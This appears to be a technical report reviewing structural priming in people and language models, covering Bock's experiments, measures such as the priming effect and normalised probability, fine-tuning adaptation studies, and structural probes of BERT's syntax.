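# Structural priming as a causal test of shared grammatical representations in language models

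## Structural priming in people and what psychologists infer from it

Structural priming is the tendency to reuse a recently encountered sentence structure. Someone who has just read "The referee was punched by one of the fans" becomes more likely to describe an unrelated picture with a passive sentence. Psycholinguists have used the effect since the 1980s to study how the mind stores grammar. Since about 2019, researchers have run the same kind of experiment on language models to test whether the models have grammatical knowledge separate from their knowledge of particular words, and whether that knowledge affects what they write. Most of the models tested are small or mid-sized and have publicly available weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

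A language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, given the text so far. It converts every token in the text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which recalculates them using the other tokens in the text. The lists are the model's internal states, and the final ones determine the probabilities. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training sets the weights, the fixed numbers that govern each step, and nobody enters a rule for the passive. If a model has anything like such a rule, it arose in training, and researchers have to infer it from the model's output or internal states. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, who mostly cannot report how they put a sentence together.

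A priming experiment needs an alternation, which is a pair of structures that express nearly the same content, so that the speaker has a real choice between them. The dative alternation pairs the double-object dative, or DO ("The girl gave the boy a ball"), with the prepositional-object dative, or PO ("The girl gave a ball to the boy"). The active/passive alternation pairs "The boy kicked the ball" with "The ball was kicked by the boy", and the genitive alternation pairs "the man's car" with "the car of the man". The experimenter presents a prime, a sentence in one of the two structures, and then observes the structure of the next sentence, the target. A prime is congruent if it has the same structure as the target and incongruent if it has the other one.

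### Bock's experiment

Kathryn Bock published the first controlled study, *Syntactic persistence in language production*, in 1986. Her participants thought they were taking a memory test. They repeated a sentence aloud (the prime) and then described a picture of an unrelated event, such as lightning striking a church. People were more likely to say "The church is being struck by lightning" after repeating a passive prime than after repeating its active counterpart, an example Branigan and Pickering (2017) use to illustrate the result in *An experimental approach to linguistic representation*. The cover story matters because a participant who guessed the purpose could copy the prime deliberately.

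*The Effects of Animacy and Syntax on Priming*, a later developmental study, reports that, for datives, Bock recorded 23% more PO than DO descriptions after PO primes and 22% more DO than PO descriptions after DO primes. Passives made up only 32 of the 170 active or passive descriptions, about 19%. Passive primes raised that share, but Bock found no priming from actives.

### Words, rhythm and meaning

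Bock's primes and targets described different events with different nouns and verbs, so if the structure recurs, something other than those words must have carried over from prime to target. The obvious candidate is an abstract representation, an internal state that encodes a structure independently of the words that fill it. But two sentences with the same structure usually share other features too, and much of the research after 1986 went into removing these one at a time.

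Function words are the most awkward confound. Every PO sentence with "give" or "hand" contains "to", so a speaker might be repeating "to" and building the rest of the sentence around it. Bock tested this in 1989, in *Closed-class immanence in sentence production*, with primes such as "The secretary is baking a cake for her boss", which contain "for" instead of "to". These primes raised the share of PO descriptions with "to" as much as primes containing "to" did.

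Bock and Helga Loebell then turned to rhythm and meaning in *Framing sentences* (1990). For rhythm, they compared "Susan brought a book to Stella" with "Susan brought a book to study". The two have the same stress pattern, but "to Stella" is a prepositional phrase and "to study" contains a verb. Only the "Stella" sentence primed PO descriptions. (Since "to" occurs in both, the comparison also counts against a crude version of the word-repetition account.)

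To test the role of meaning, they used sentences that resemble passives only in form. "The 747 was landing by the airport's control tower" is an intransitive locative, in which the tower is only the place where the plane lands. In the passive "The 747 was alerted by the airport's control tower", the tower alerts the plane. On a standard analysis, both sentences have the same arrangement of phrases, with a subject, an auxiliary, a verb and a prepositional phrase. Participants produced as many passives after the locatives as after true passives. For almost thirty years, psychologists treated this as the best evidence that people store sentence structure without words or meaning attached.

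Bock and Loebell acknowledged a flaw in their experiment. All their locative primes contained "by" and a form of "be", as passives do, and none of the active primes did. In *How abstract is syntax?*, Ziegler, Bencini and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 300 participants and added locatives that had neither word. Each participant read 32 prime sentences aloud, 16 active and 16 of one other type, and described a picture after each.

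| Prime | Example | In common with a passive target | Effect on passives, compared with active primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The 747 was radioed by the airport control tower | phrase structure, roles, "be", "by" | more passives |
| Locative with "by" | The 747 was landing by the airport control tower | phrase structure, "be", "by" | more passives, as with passive primes |
| Locative without "by" | The 747 has landed near the airport control tower | phrase structure | no priming |

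A weak experiment is unlikely to explain the missing effect. Ziegler and colleagues calculated that they had about a 94% chance of detecting priming of the usual size in each condition. The substitute prepositions were also rarer on average than "by", and rare material tends to prime more strongly, so if anything their frequency should have increased priming. However, the new locatives replaced both "by" and "be", so it is unclear whether one of the two words causes most of the priming.

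The same paper questions Bock's syntactic explanation of priming with "for" datives. Baking a cake for someone and taking a cake to someone are similar kinds of event, and sentences about both put the thing before the person. Either similarity could produce the priming. Chang, Bock and Goldberg (2003) provide independent evidence that the order in which a sentence mentions the parts of an event can prime. They compared "The maid rubbed the table with polish" with "The maid rubbed polish onto the table". The two sentences have the same phrase structure and differ only in the order of place and substance, yet speakers tended to repeat that order in their own descriptions.

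Ziegler and colleagues say that most published results leave room for some explanation other than abstract syntactic priming, though they do not deny that such priming exists. Evidence from Dutch is harder to explain in other ways. Dutch speakers can put an auxiliary before or after the participle (the equivalents of "was blocked" and "blocked was") without changing the words or the meaning, and Hartsuiker and Westenberg (2000) found that people tend to repeat the order they have just encountered. Even there, the rhythm changes with the order, and rhythm is one of the confounds that Ziegler and colleagues list.

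Ziegler, Snedeker and Wittenberg (2017), in *Priming is swell but its far from simple*, had already questioned whether a stored structure really lacks words. On an intermediate view, a speaker might store the passive as a frame with "by" built in and open slots for everything else. That frame would still be abstract with respect to nouns and verbs, but it would not be the empty tree that Bock and Loebell seemed to have found. Experiments on language models face the same problem, because repeating "by" could also raise the probability a model assigns to a passive.

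### How large the effect is

Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, pooled the published experiments from 1986 to 2013. After exclusions they had 343 experimental conditions from 69 papers. They measured priming as a log odds ratio. Let $p$ be the share of descriptions that use a structure after a prime with that structure, and $q$ the share after the comparison prime:

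$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If people use the passive 34% of the time after passive primes and 20% after active ones, the log odds ratio is 0.72, so the odds of a passive are roughly twice as high after a passive prime. Studies normally compare the two primes with each other, even when they also include a neutral baseline, so the measure combines the priming effects of both structures.

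When prime and target shared no important words, the average odds ratio was 1.67, which would raise a structure that speakers otherwise use half the time to 63%. When they did, the ratio was 3.26, which would raise the same structure to 77%. The larger effect with shared words is called the lexical boost. Pickering and Branigan first demonstrated it in 1998 with a sentence-completion task. People who had completed "The racing driver showed the helpful mechanic…" were much more likely to complete "The patient showed…" with a DO structure than people whose prime had the verb "gave", although "gave" also primed the structure.

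The figure of 1.67 provides little evidence on the function-word dispute, because Mahowald and colleagues coded overlap by "critical words", and their no-overlap group includes Bock's 1989 primes with "to" followed by targets with "to". The figure does show that priming does not need a repeated noun or verb, and that the effect is too regular to be peculiar to a few laboratories.

The size of the average is probably somewhat uncertain as well. The estimate fell from 1.68 in their full regression model to 1.46 for the papers whose raw data they obtained, though they thought the gap might be noise. They also estimated statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. Average power was 82% for studies that simply tested for priming but only 53% for studies of what strengthens or weakens it, which is a reason for caution about any single finding of the second kind, including the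 finer details of the lexical boost.

The other regularity that matters for language models is the inverse frequency effect, in which a rarer or less expected prime causes stronger priming. Bock's result fits it, since the uncommon passive primed and the common active did not. So does a 2016 study by Segaert and colleagues, in which passive primes strongly influenced people's choice of structure and active primes did not. But Dell and Ferreira (2016) note in *Thirty years of structural priming* that when Segaert and colleagues measured how quickly people began to speak, it was the active primes that helped them start sooner.

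### Residual activation and implicit learning

Psychologists have two main explanations for these effects. On the residual activation account, which Pickering and Branigan developed in the 1990s, reading or saying a PO sentence activates a person's stored PO structure. The activation fades gradually, and someone choosing between PO and DO before it has faded is more likely to choose PO. The account also explains the lexical boost if verbs are linked to the structures they occur in, because repeating "showed" then reactivates the link as well as the structure.

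The account predicts that priming should fade as other sentences intervene. Bock and Griffin (2000) tested this in *The Persistence of Structural Priming* and found priming undiminished after ten intervening sentences. They proposed that priming is a form of implicit learning, a lasting adjustment that the speaker makes without noticing. In later work, priming accumulated over a series of primes and lasted at least a week. People with amnesia, who cannot remember the prime sentence, still show long-lasting priming.

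Franklin Chang, Gary Dell and Kathryn Bock turned the learning account into a computer model in *Becoming syntactic* (2006). The model is a small neural network that learns language by predicting the next word. The difference between its prediction and the actual word, called the prediction error, determines how much its connections change. Chang and colleagues left this learning on while the network processed the prime, so a PO prime shifted the connections slightly in favour of PO sentences, and the network showed priming. On this view, priming is a by-product of the process by which people acquire grammar. The inverse frequency effect follows because an unexpected structure produces a larger error and so a larger change in the connections.

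The learning account explains the lexical boost less well, because the boost is short-lived. In the meta-analysis, filler sentences between prime and target weakened ordinary priming a little but almost eliminated the boost. Many researchers therefore attribute structural priming to slow learning and the boost to a brief memory of the actual words. But Bernolet and colleagues (2016) found that priming without repeated words is also considerably stronger when the target immediately follows the prime, which suggests that some short-term memory contributes there too.

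Like the Chang network, a language model learns by predicting the next word. In ordinary use, however, its weights stay fixed while it processes text, so a prime can affect its output only through its internal states. If a language model shows an inverse frequency effect under these conditions, weight changes during processing cannot be the cause.

### From priming to representation

Holly Branigan and Martin Pickering, psychologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued in their 2017 article that the pattern of which sentences prime which others can show how people represent language. Their premise is that if processing one stimulus affects the processing of another, the two share some aspect of their representation.

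They offer this as a replacement for linguists' heavy reliance on acceptability judgments, in which native speakers say whether a sentence sounds right. A speaker may reject a sentence because the grammar rules it out, because it is improbable, or because it is too hard to process, and the judgment does not reveal which. Psycholinguists call this source ambiguity. Priming does not require people to judge sentences, and it works with young children and with people who have aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. Understanding a sentence also primes later speech about as strongly as speaking one does. Branigan and Pickering take that as a sign that priming reflects something people use in both activities. From the accumulated results they infer a single, fairly shallow level of syntax, connected to a level of meaning and a level of sound.

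A linguist can resist the inference from priming to grammar by separating grammar from processing. Noam Chomsky argued in 1981 that an experiment always tests a theory of grammar together with a theory of how people process sentences, and that when the two jointly fail it is unreasonable to assume that the grammar is at fault. Branigan and Pickering reply that it is simpler to assume a single representation. They argue that people must use some representation when they speak, and that without compelling evidence there is no reason to posit a second one that never shows up in behaviour.

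In one of the commentaries published alongside the article, *Can structural priming answer the important questions about language?*, Martin, Huettig and Nieuwland (2017) object that priming is also subject to source ambiguity. Priming draws on implicit memory, and what people retain there may differ from what they use while producing or understanding a sentence. A priming effect therefore depends on both a representation and a memory process, and the observer sees only their combined result.

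This objection seems right as far as it goes, and the history of the locative experiment supports it. Branigan and Pickering's premise lets us conclude that two sentences share *some* aspect of their representation. In 1990 that aspect looked like bare phrase structure, and in 2019 it looked more like a preposition and an auxiliary. The effect had replicated, but the controls had changed, and an inference from priming to an abstract representation is only as secure as the experiment's controls. Priming still has an advantage over acceptability judgments, because an experimenter can vary the prime systematically and see which changes remove the effect.

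### Priming from Spanish to English

Researchers can avoid repeated words altogether by putting the prime in another language. Hartsuiker, Pickering and Veltkamp (2004), in *Is Syntax Separate or Shared Between Languages?*, did this with Spanish-English bilinguals, who took turns describing cards in a dialogue game. One player in each pair was secretly working for the experimenters and described her cards in Spanish from a script. The other player then described the next card in English.

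Their conference abstract, *Is syntax shared between languages?*, describes four kinds of Spanish prime: actives, passives, intransitive sentences as a neutral control, and "dislocated" actives that put the object first and the subject last, an order English does not allow. Participants used significantly more English passives after a Spanish passive than after a control sentence. Neither kind of active had any effect. Bock had found the same asymmetry within English.

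A Spanish passive introduces the agent with "por", so the bilinguals in this experiment could not have been repeating "by" when they produced English passives. Hartsuiker and colleagues concluded that bilinguals store the passive once and use it in both languages, but two linked passives, one for each language, would produce the same result. Twelve years later, the meta-analysis found that crosslingual priming, in which prime and target are in different languages, was numerically weaker than priming within a first language, but the difference was not statistically significant.

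## How priming is measured in a language model

Psychologists measure how strongly a prime affects people's choice of structure by collecting many descriptions and counting how often each structure appears. A language model assigns a probability to every token in a text, so researchers can place a prime before a target and measure how probable the target becomes, without having the model generate a sentence. They turn these probabilities into a measure of priming in several ways, and the two most common can lead to different conclusions about the same model and sentences.

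### The probability of a target

Every measure starts from the log probability of a target $T$, made up of tokens $T_1$ to $T_n$, after a prime $P$:

$$\log P(T\mid P)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(T_i\mid P,\,T_1,\dots,T_{i-1})$$

Each term is the log probability of one token, given the prime and the target tokens before it. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and it avoids extremely small numbers. The average sentence in one widely used priming corpus has a probability of about $10^{-18}$. With natural logarithms, a difference of 0.69 means one probability is twice the other.

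This total depends on more than structure, since rare nouns and extra tokens also lower it. "The chef gives a hat to the swimmer" is one word longer than "The chef gives the swimmer a hat", so its raw probability could be lower even if the model had no preference for the DO structure. A measure of priming therefore has to compare a sentence's probability after different primes.

### The priming effect

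Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, keep the target fixed and change the prime. Their priming effect (PE) for a structure $X$, with $Y$ as its alternative, is

$$PE(X)=\log P(T_X\mid P_X)-\log P(T_X\mid P_Y)$$

The two primes have the same content words but differ in structure. For the PO target "The guest threw the pot to the lady", the congruent prime might be "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker" and the incongruent one "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken". PE(PO) is positive if the target is more probable after the congruent prime. PE(DO) is the corresponding score for DO targets. Sinclair and colleagues pair each target with ten different primes and average the results so no single prime has much influence. Their corpus, Prime-LM, has 1,500 targets and 15,000 prime-target pairs for each structure.

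Because the same target appears in both terms, its unprimed log probability cancels out. The formula also has no neutral condition, so a PE(PO) of 0.29 could mean that the PO prime raised the target's probability, that the DO prime lowered it, or both. An unprimed baseline can separate these cases. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, use one in an experiment that replaces the prime with a direct intervention on the model's internal states. They require the intervention for PO to raise the model's preference for PO above its unprimed level and the intervention for DO to lower it.

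A prime can also make both targets more probable, perhaps because it resembles ordinary text more closely than the other prime. One PE may then be positive and the other negative. Sinclair and colleagues call this biased priming and do not count it as evidence of structural priming. They count symmetrical priming, where both scores are positive, and to some extent asymmetrical priming, where one score is positive and the other is near zero.

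They also argue that their scores can be compared directly with the log odds ratios in the meta-analysis of human experiments by Mahowald and colleagues. When $p$ and $q$ are around $10^{-18}$, $1-p$ and $1-q$ are practically 1, and the log odds ratio reduces to $\log p-\log q$, which is the PE. The algebra is right, but the human data use the odds of one structure against its alternative, while the PE uses the odds of one exact sentence against every other text the model could produce. The closest equivalent of the human figure is the sum of PE(PO) and PE(DO), as the worked example below shows.

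### Normalised probability

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, took a different approach, because they wanted to compare models with published experiments on people. In those experiments the result is the share of descriptions with one structure. Michaelov and colleagues compute the equivalent for a model by supposing that it must produce one of the two targets. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, write the normalised probability of a PO target after a PO prime as

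$$P_N(T_{PO}\mid P_{PO})=\frac{P(T_{PO}\mid P_{PO})}{P(T_{PO}\mid P_{PO})+P(T_{DO}\mid P_{PO})}$$

A model shows priming if this value is higher than $P_N(T_{PO}\mid P_{DO})$, the normalised probability of the same target after a DO prime. The two targets' normalised probabilities after any one prime add up to 1, so researchers analyse only one target structure.

The measure imitates a human result, but Michaelov and colleagues mainly report the direction of each effect, not its size. Unlike the model, people in these experiments see a picture of the event they describe. A multilingual model's preference between two structures may also reflect how common related structures are in any of its training languages.

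### One set of numbers, two answers

In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) describe the measure used by Michaelov and colleagues as an adaptation of the PE. The two measures are closely related but not interchangeable, and none of these papers works out the difference. The calculation below, which is original to this report, applies both formulas to four probabilities that Michaelov and colleagues invented to illustrate their method, and then to an altered set.

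| | Original numbers | Skewed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| PO target after PO prime | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| DO target after PO prime | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PO target after DO prime | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| DO target after DO prime | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Normalised PO probability after PO prime | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Normalised PO probability after DO prime | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| PE(PO) | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| PE(DO) | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| PE(PO) + PE(DO) | 0.98 | 1.10 |

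With the original numbers, both measures indicate priming. The normalised probability of a PO target is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80 after a PO prime and 0.03/(0.03 + 0.02) = 0.60 after a DO prime. The priming effects are ln(0.04/0.03) = 0.29 for PO and ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.69 for DO. Each target is 0.01 more probable after a congruent prime than after an incongruent one, but the DO effect is more than twice as large because the DO target has a lower probability after the incongruent prime. A larger priming effect for one structure does not necessarily mean that the model encodes that structure better.

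The sum of the two effects connects the measures. Rearranging the four probabilities gives

$$PE(PO)+PE(DO)=\log\frac{P(T_{PO}\mid P_{PO})}{P(T_{DO}\mid P_{PO})}-\log\frac{P(T_{PO}\mid P_{DO})}{P(T_{DO}\mid P_{DO})}$$

Each fraction on the right is the odds of PO against DO after one of the primes. Dividing a normalised probability by 1 minus itself gives the same odds, as in 0.80/0.20 = 0.04/0.01. So the sum is the log odds ratio between the two normalised probabilities: ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.98. Because odds increase with probability, the sum is positive exactly when the normalised probability is higher after the congruent prime.

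The sum can be positive even when one of its parts is negative, as in the skewed numbers. The normalised probability rises from 0.50 to 0.75, a larger increase than in the original numbers. But the PO target is less probable after a PO prime than after a DO prime, so PE(PO) is −0.29. Researchers using normalised probability would report priming, while those using the PE would report priming only for DO and might classify the result as biased.

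Which conclusion is better depends on the question. The DO prime raises the combined probability of the two targets from 0.04 to 0.08, and normalising removes that difference. Removing it makes sense when testing whether the prime shifts the choice between structures, and human experiments that compare shares of descriptions remove it too. Testing whether each structure primes itself requires both PE scores. This matters in practice because Jumelet and colleagues found positive effects in both directions for only 26 to 38% of the dative items without shared words.

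The two measures are also guaranteed to agree in sign only for a single item, not for an average over items. Suppose the congruent prime raises the normalised probability from 0.50 to 0.60 in one item and lowers it from 0.99 to 0.98 in another. The average normalised probability rises by 0.045, but the average log odds ratio is −0.15, because a change from 0.99 to 0.98 roughly halves the odds. When the model already strongly prefers one structure, even a large change in the odds changes the normalised probability only slightly. For example, the odds ratio that moves one target from 0.60 to 0.80 moves another from 0.01 to only about 0.026.

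### Priming at each token

A sentence-level score does not show which words of the target the prime affected. Jumelet and colleagues therefore define a token-level priming effect:

$$w\text{-}PE(X,i)=\log P(T_i\mid P_X,T_{<i})-\log P(T_i\mid P_Y,T_{<i})$$

Here $T_i$ is token $i$ of a target with structure $X$, and $T_{<i}$ is the part of the target before it. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the token-level effects add up to the sentence-level PE.

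The decomposition shows a problem with the PE for datives. The targets "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" begin with the same four words, and after a given prime the model assigns those words the same probabilities in both targets. Over those words, the PO and DO calculations differ only in which prime counts as congruent, so whatever the words add to PE(PO) they subtract from PE(DO). Jumelet and colleagues estimate that such tokens make up roughly half of the score, which partly explains why the PO and DO scores are strongly negatively correlated in every model they tested. When they counted only the tokens from the fifth word on, the correlation in Llama-2-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model tuned for conversation, weakened from −0.76 to −0.52.

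This could account for the entire negative score in the skewed example. If the four shared words are twice as probable after the DO prime as after the PO prime, they contribute −0.69 to PE(PO) and +0.69 to PE(DO). Without them, PE(PO) is 0.41 and PE(DO) is 0.69, so the apparently biased model shows priming for both structures. Normalised probability does not need this correction, because the probability of the shared words appears in both the numerator and denominator and cancels out. Other alternations need little correction. For example, an active sentence and its passive counterpart usually differ from the second word.

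Token-level effects also need careful interpretation, because each one is conditional on the earlier words of the target. After "The girl gave the ball", the word "to" is already likely whatever the prime was, so the prime may not raise its probability much further. A small effect at that position does not mean the prime had no influence on the structure.

All these scores use targets that researchers choose in advance, and Jumelet and colleagues acknowledge that this does not test open-ended production. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) instead give models a prime and the beginning of a sentence to complete, then count how many completions are PO, DO or neither.

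### Statistical tests

The usual test is a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for repeated measurements of the same material. Michaelov and colleagues and Arnett and colleagues both fit one with the form

$$y_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_{ij}+u_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the normalised probability of the target in item $i$ after prime $j$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 for a congruent prime and 0 for an incongruent one. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the average change due to the prime, and the test asks whether it differs from zero. An item is one set of matched primes and targets. The random intercept $u_i$ gives each item its own baseline, so a verb that strongly favours PO does not distort the comparison.

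A significant result is evidence that the effect would also appear with new items of the same kind. It does not show that the effect would appear in another model, even one with the same design and training text but different random starting weights. In a human experiment, variation among participants helps show whether an effect would appear in other people. A single language model with fixed weights is more like one participant who gives the same answer to a question every time.

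Jumelet and colleagues fitted a regression to the pooled results of their models, with a random intercept for each model, much as psychologists do with speakers. The regression predicted the PE from properties of the primes and targets, such as shared words and how surprising the prime is. These properties explained about 26% of the variation between prime-target pairs for PO and 23% for DO.

Studies of many models and languages run many tests. Michaelov and colleagues report 16 comparisons for each of seven models, or 112 in total. At the conventional 5% threshold, five or six of those would be significant by chance even if no model showed priming. They therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results, as do Arnett and colleagues. Both use a procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. It ranks the $m$ tests from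 the smallest $p$-value to the largest, finds the last one whose $p$-value is at most its rank times $0.05/m$, and counts that test and every test before it as significant.

### Priming by context and priming by fine-tuning

All the methods so far keep the model's weights fixed and include the prime in its input. Priming of this kind is a form of in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour caused by the text in its prompt. Earlier studies used fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a small amount of new text. The prime then changes the weights, as it does in the Chang network. Sinclair and colleagues compare priming by context with residual activation in people, and priming by fine-tuning with implicit learning.

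Van Schijndel and Linzen (2018), in *A Neural Model of Adaptation in Reading*, used an LSTM trained on 90 million words of English Wikipedia. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory of it. After each test sentence, they updated the model's weights based on its prediction error on that sentence. On a set of ten stories and factual narratives, updating lowered the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among, from 141 to 87. The updated model also predicted the reading times of 181 people better than the fixed model did.

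These gains could come from vocabulary alone, so van Schijndel and Linzen ran two tests of syntax. One used sentences such as "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid", where a reader at first takes "warned" for the main verb. The model's surprisal, the negative log probability of a word, was high at "conducted", which rules out that reading. The extra surprisal, compared with an unambiguous version of the same sentence, shrank as the model met more sentences of this type. An earlier experiment had found a similar pattern in people's reading times, although van Schijndel and Linzen mention that a later study questioned that result.

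In the other test they mixed 100 DO sentences into 1,000 unrelated ones, updated the model on all of them and then froze its weights. At the best learning rate (which sets the size of each update), perplexity fell by 84% on new DO sentences with different content words and by 94% on PO versions of the training sentences, which kept the vocabulary but changed the structure. At higher learning rates the model lost more of its gains on structure than on vocabulary. The 84% is hard to interpret by itself because the test sets did not include new PO sentences with new words. Some of the improvement may come from the model adapting to short, templated sentences.

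Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, adapted the technique to measure the similarity of structures. They used 75 LSTMs of five sizes, trained on 2 to 20 million tokens. They fine-tuned each model on 20 sentences with one structure, then tested it on 50 sentences with the same or a different structure. Five of the seven structures were types of relative clause, such as "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed" and "the conspiracy welcomed by the employee". The other two joined verb phrases with "and". Their basic measure, $A(Y\mid X)$, is the fall in surprisal on structure $Y$ after fine-tuning on structure $X$.

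They found that sentences with a high initial surprisal improved more, whatever the model had been fine-tuned on. To correct for this, they fitted a straight line to the relationship and subtracted it:

$$AE(Y\mid X)=A(Y\mid X)-\beta_1\,Surp(Y)$$

where $Surp(Y)$ is the surprisal before fine-tuning, centred on its mean. The resulting adaptation effect was largest when the two structures were the same, for all seven. Fine-tuning on one type of relative clause also helped more with other relative clauses than with the sentences joined by "and".

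Most of the related structures share function words, so Prasad and colleagues repeated the procedure on models with no previous training, which could learn only from the 20 sentences. When a class shared function words, the trained models separated it from other sentences more clearly than the untrained ones, which suggests that the trained models had learned something beyond those words. But the trained models did no better than the untrained ones on relative clauses as a whole, which have no function word common to all of them. The advantage for the narrower classes shrank with more training text. Models that treated relative clauses as more alike also did not get verb agreement right more often in sentences containing them.

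Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, showed that the main test requires little syntax. They ran it on an n-gram model, which predicts each word only from the few words before it, and on the original LSTMs after fine-tuning them on sentences with scrambled word order. In both cases, for six of the seven structures, fine-tuning on a structure helped more with that structure than with the others. The effects were smaller than those Prasad and colleagues found, but that study had set no minimum size for a meaningful effect. Kodner and Gupta suspect that word order and similarities in vocabulary together produce the larger effect in the LSTMs. Their scrambled test does not rule out that the LSTMs also represent syntax, since the models had already learned from ordinary text.

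Sinclair and colleagues also object that the adaptation effect measures how one prime structure affects two different targets, so Prasad and colleagues had to correct for initial surprisal. That correction works only if the relationship between initial surprisal and the adaptation effect is linear with the same scatter throughout, and Sinclair and colleagues found neither condition in their own experiments. The PE avoids the problem by comparing the effects of two primes on one target. Researchers could also use it with fine-tuning, by updating one copy of a model on each prime and comparing the probabilities that the two copies assign to the target.

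Keeping the weights fixed has an advantage whichever metric is used. If a model changes its predictions after fine-tuning on 20 similar sentences, it may have learned the pattern from those sentences, as the untrained models must have done. If its weights are fixed, any sensitivity to the prime's structure comes from earlier training. But a model can fail a test of priming by context even if it represents structure well. Sinclair and colleagues tested two LSTMs trained on sentences in shuffled order and found no notable priming. Such training does not teach a model that one sentence bears on the next, so the result does not show whether these models encode sentence structure.

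## What probing classifiers show and what they leave open

A priming test measures only a model's output, so a model can encode sentence structure and still fail the test, as the LSTMs trained on shuffled sentences may have done. Researchers can also examine a model's internal states directly, usually with a probing classifier, or probe, which is a small model trained to predict a linguistic property from those states.

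### How to build a probe

To test whether a language model's states encode parts of speech, such as noun and verb, a researcher runs sentences through the model with its weights fixed and saves each word's state at one layer, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. She pairs each state with the word's part of speech, which linguists have already marked, and trains a classifier to predict the part of speech from the state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and training adjusts only the weights in that sum. She then applies the probe to new sentences and counts how many words it labels correctly.

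In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe on representations from ELMo, an LSTM-based language model from 2018. The probe chose the correct part-of-speech label out of 45 for 97.2% of words.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probe for grammatical connections between words, rather than for properties of single words such as part of speech. They define the distance between two words as the number of edges on the path between them in the sentence's dependency tree, where an edge joins each word to the word it depends on. Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence, but their distance is 4 because the path between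 them passes through "to", "ran" and "chef". "Chef" and "was" have a distance of 1, although there are five words between them.

The hypothesis is that one linear transformation of the states reproduces these distances in every sentence. Let $h_i$ and $h_j$ be the states of two words, with $m$ numbers each, and let $B$ be a matrix with $k$ rows and $m$ columns. The probe's squared distance is

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

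The probe subtracts one state from the other, multiplies the result by $B$ to get $k$ numbers, and adds up their squares. For example, with $k=2$ and invented values, if the two numbers for "chef" and "was" are 0.6 and 0.8, the squared distance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the numbers for "store" and "was" are −1.6 and 1.2, it is 4. Training adjusts $B$ to minimize the average gap between these squared distances and the true tree distances, over all pairs of words in about 40,000 parsed sentences of newspaper text.

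Hewitt and Manning scored the probe on new sentences by joining the words of each into the tree with the smallest total distance and counting how many edges matched the correct tree. They tested ELMo and BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The probe recovered 82.5% of the edges with the larger version of BERT. Joining every word to its neighbour recovers 48.9%, and the strongest baseline, ELMo's word vectors passed through an untrained LSTM, reached 59.8%. Accuracy stopped rising once $k$ reached 64 or 128, although the states in the larger BERT have 1,024 numbers, so the tree information that the probe finds lies in a small subspace, a limited set of directions in the space of possible states.

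Hewitt and Manning deliberately chose a weak probe because a strong one could do much of the parsing itself. They concede that a deep neural network would almost certainly parse better from the same hidden states.

### Trees in other languages

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, applied the structural probe to a 110-million-parameter version of BERT trained on text in 104 languages. They tested whether a matrix $B$ fitted to some languages also recovers trees in another. The table gives averages over the eleven languages they probed. Each gain is relative to the better of two baselines: joining neighbouring words (47.9%) and using a copy of the model with untrained upper layers (52.9%).

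| Training languages for the probe | Edges recovered | Gain over better baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The test language itself | 76.8% | 22.0 points |
| All eleven languages | 74.1% | 19.2 points |
| The ten other languages | 70.4% | 15.5 points |
| The single best other language | 68.5% | 13.7 points |

A probe trained without the test language thus achieved about 70% of the gain of a probe trained on it. The last row is slightly inflated because Chi and colleagues picked the best source language after seeing the scores. Word order seems to matter little. Probes trained on languages that put adjectives before nouns recovered the link between a French noun and its adjective 84% of the time when the adjective came first and 86% when it came second.

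Chi and colleagues also took the difference between the probe's transformed states for two grammatically linked words and plotted these differences for many sentences. The points formed clusters that largely matched grammatical relations such as subject and object, and the same relation in different languages usually shared a cluster. The probe could not have memorised these categories, because its training data contained no labels for them.

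But transfer was uneven. For Chinese, the probe trained on the other ten languages gained only 7 points, compared with 22 for a probe trained on Chinese. Chi and colleagues could not rule out shared word pieces as the source of transfer for every pair of languages, although pairs with few pieces in common still showed some transfer. They also described the idea that these properties affect the model's decisions as "a claim our methods cannot support".

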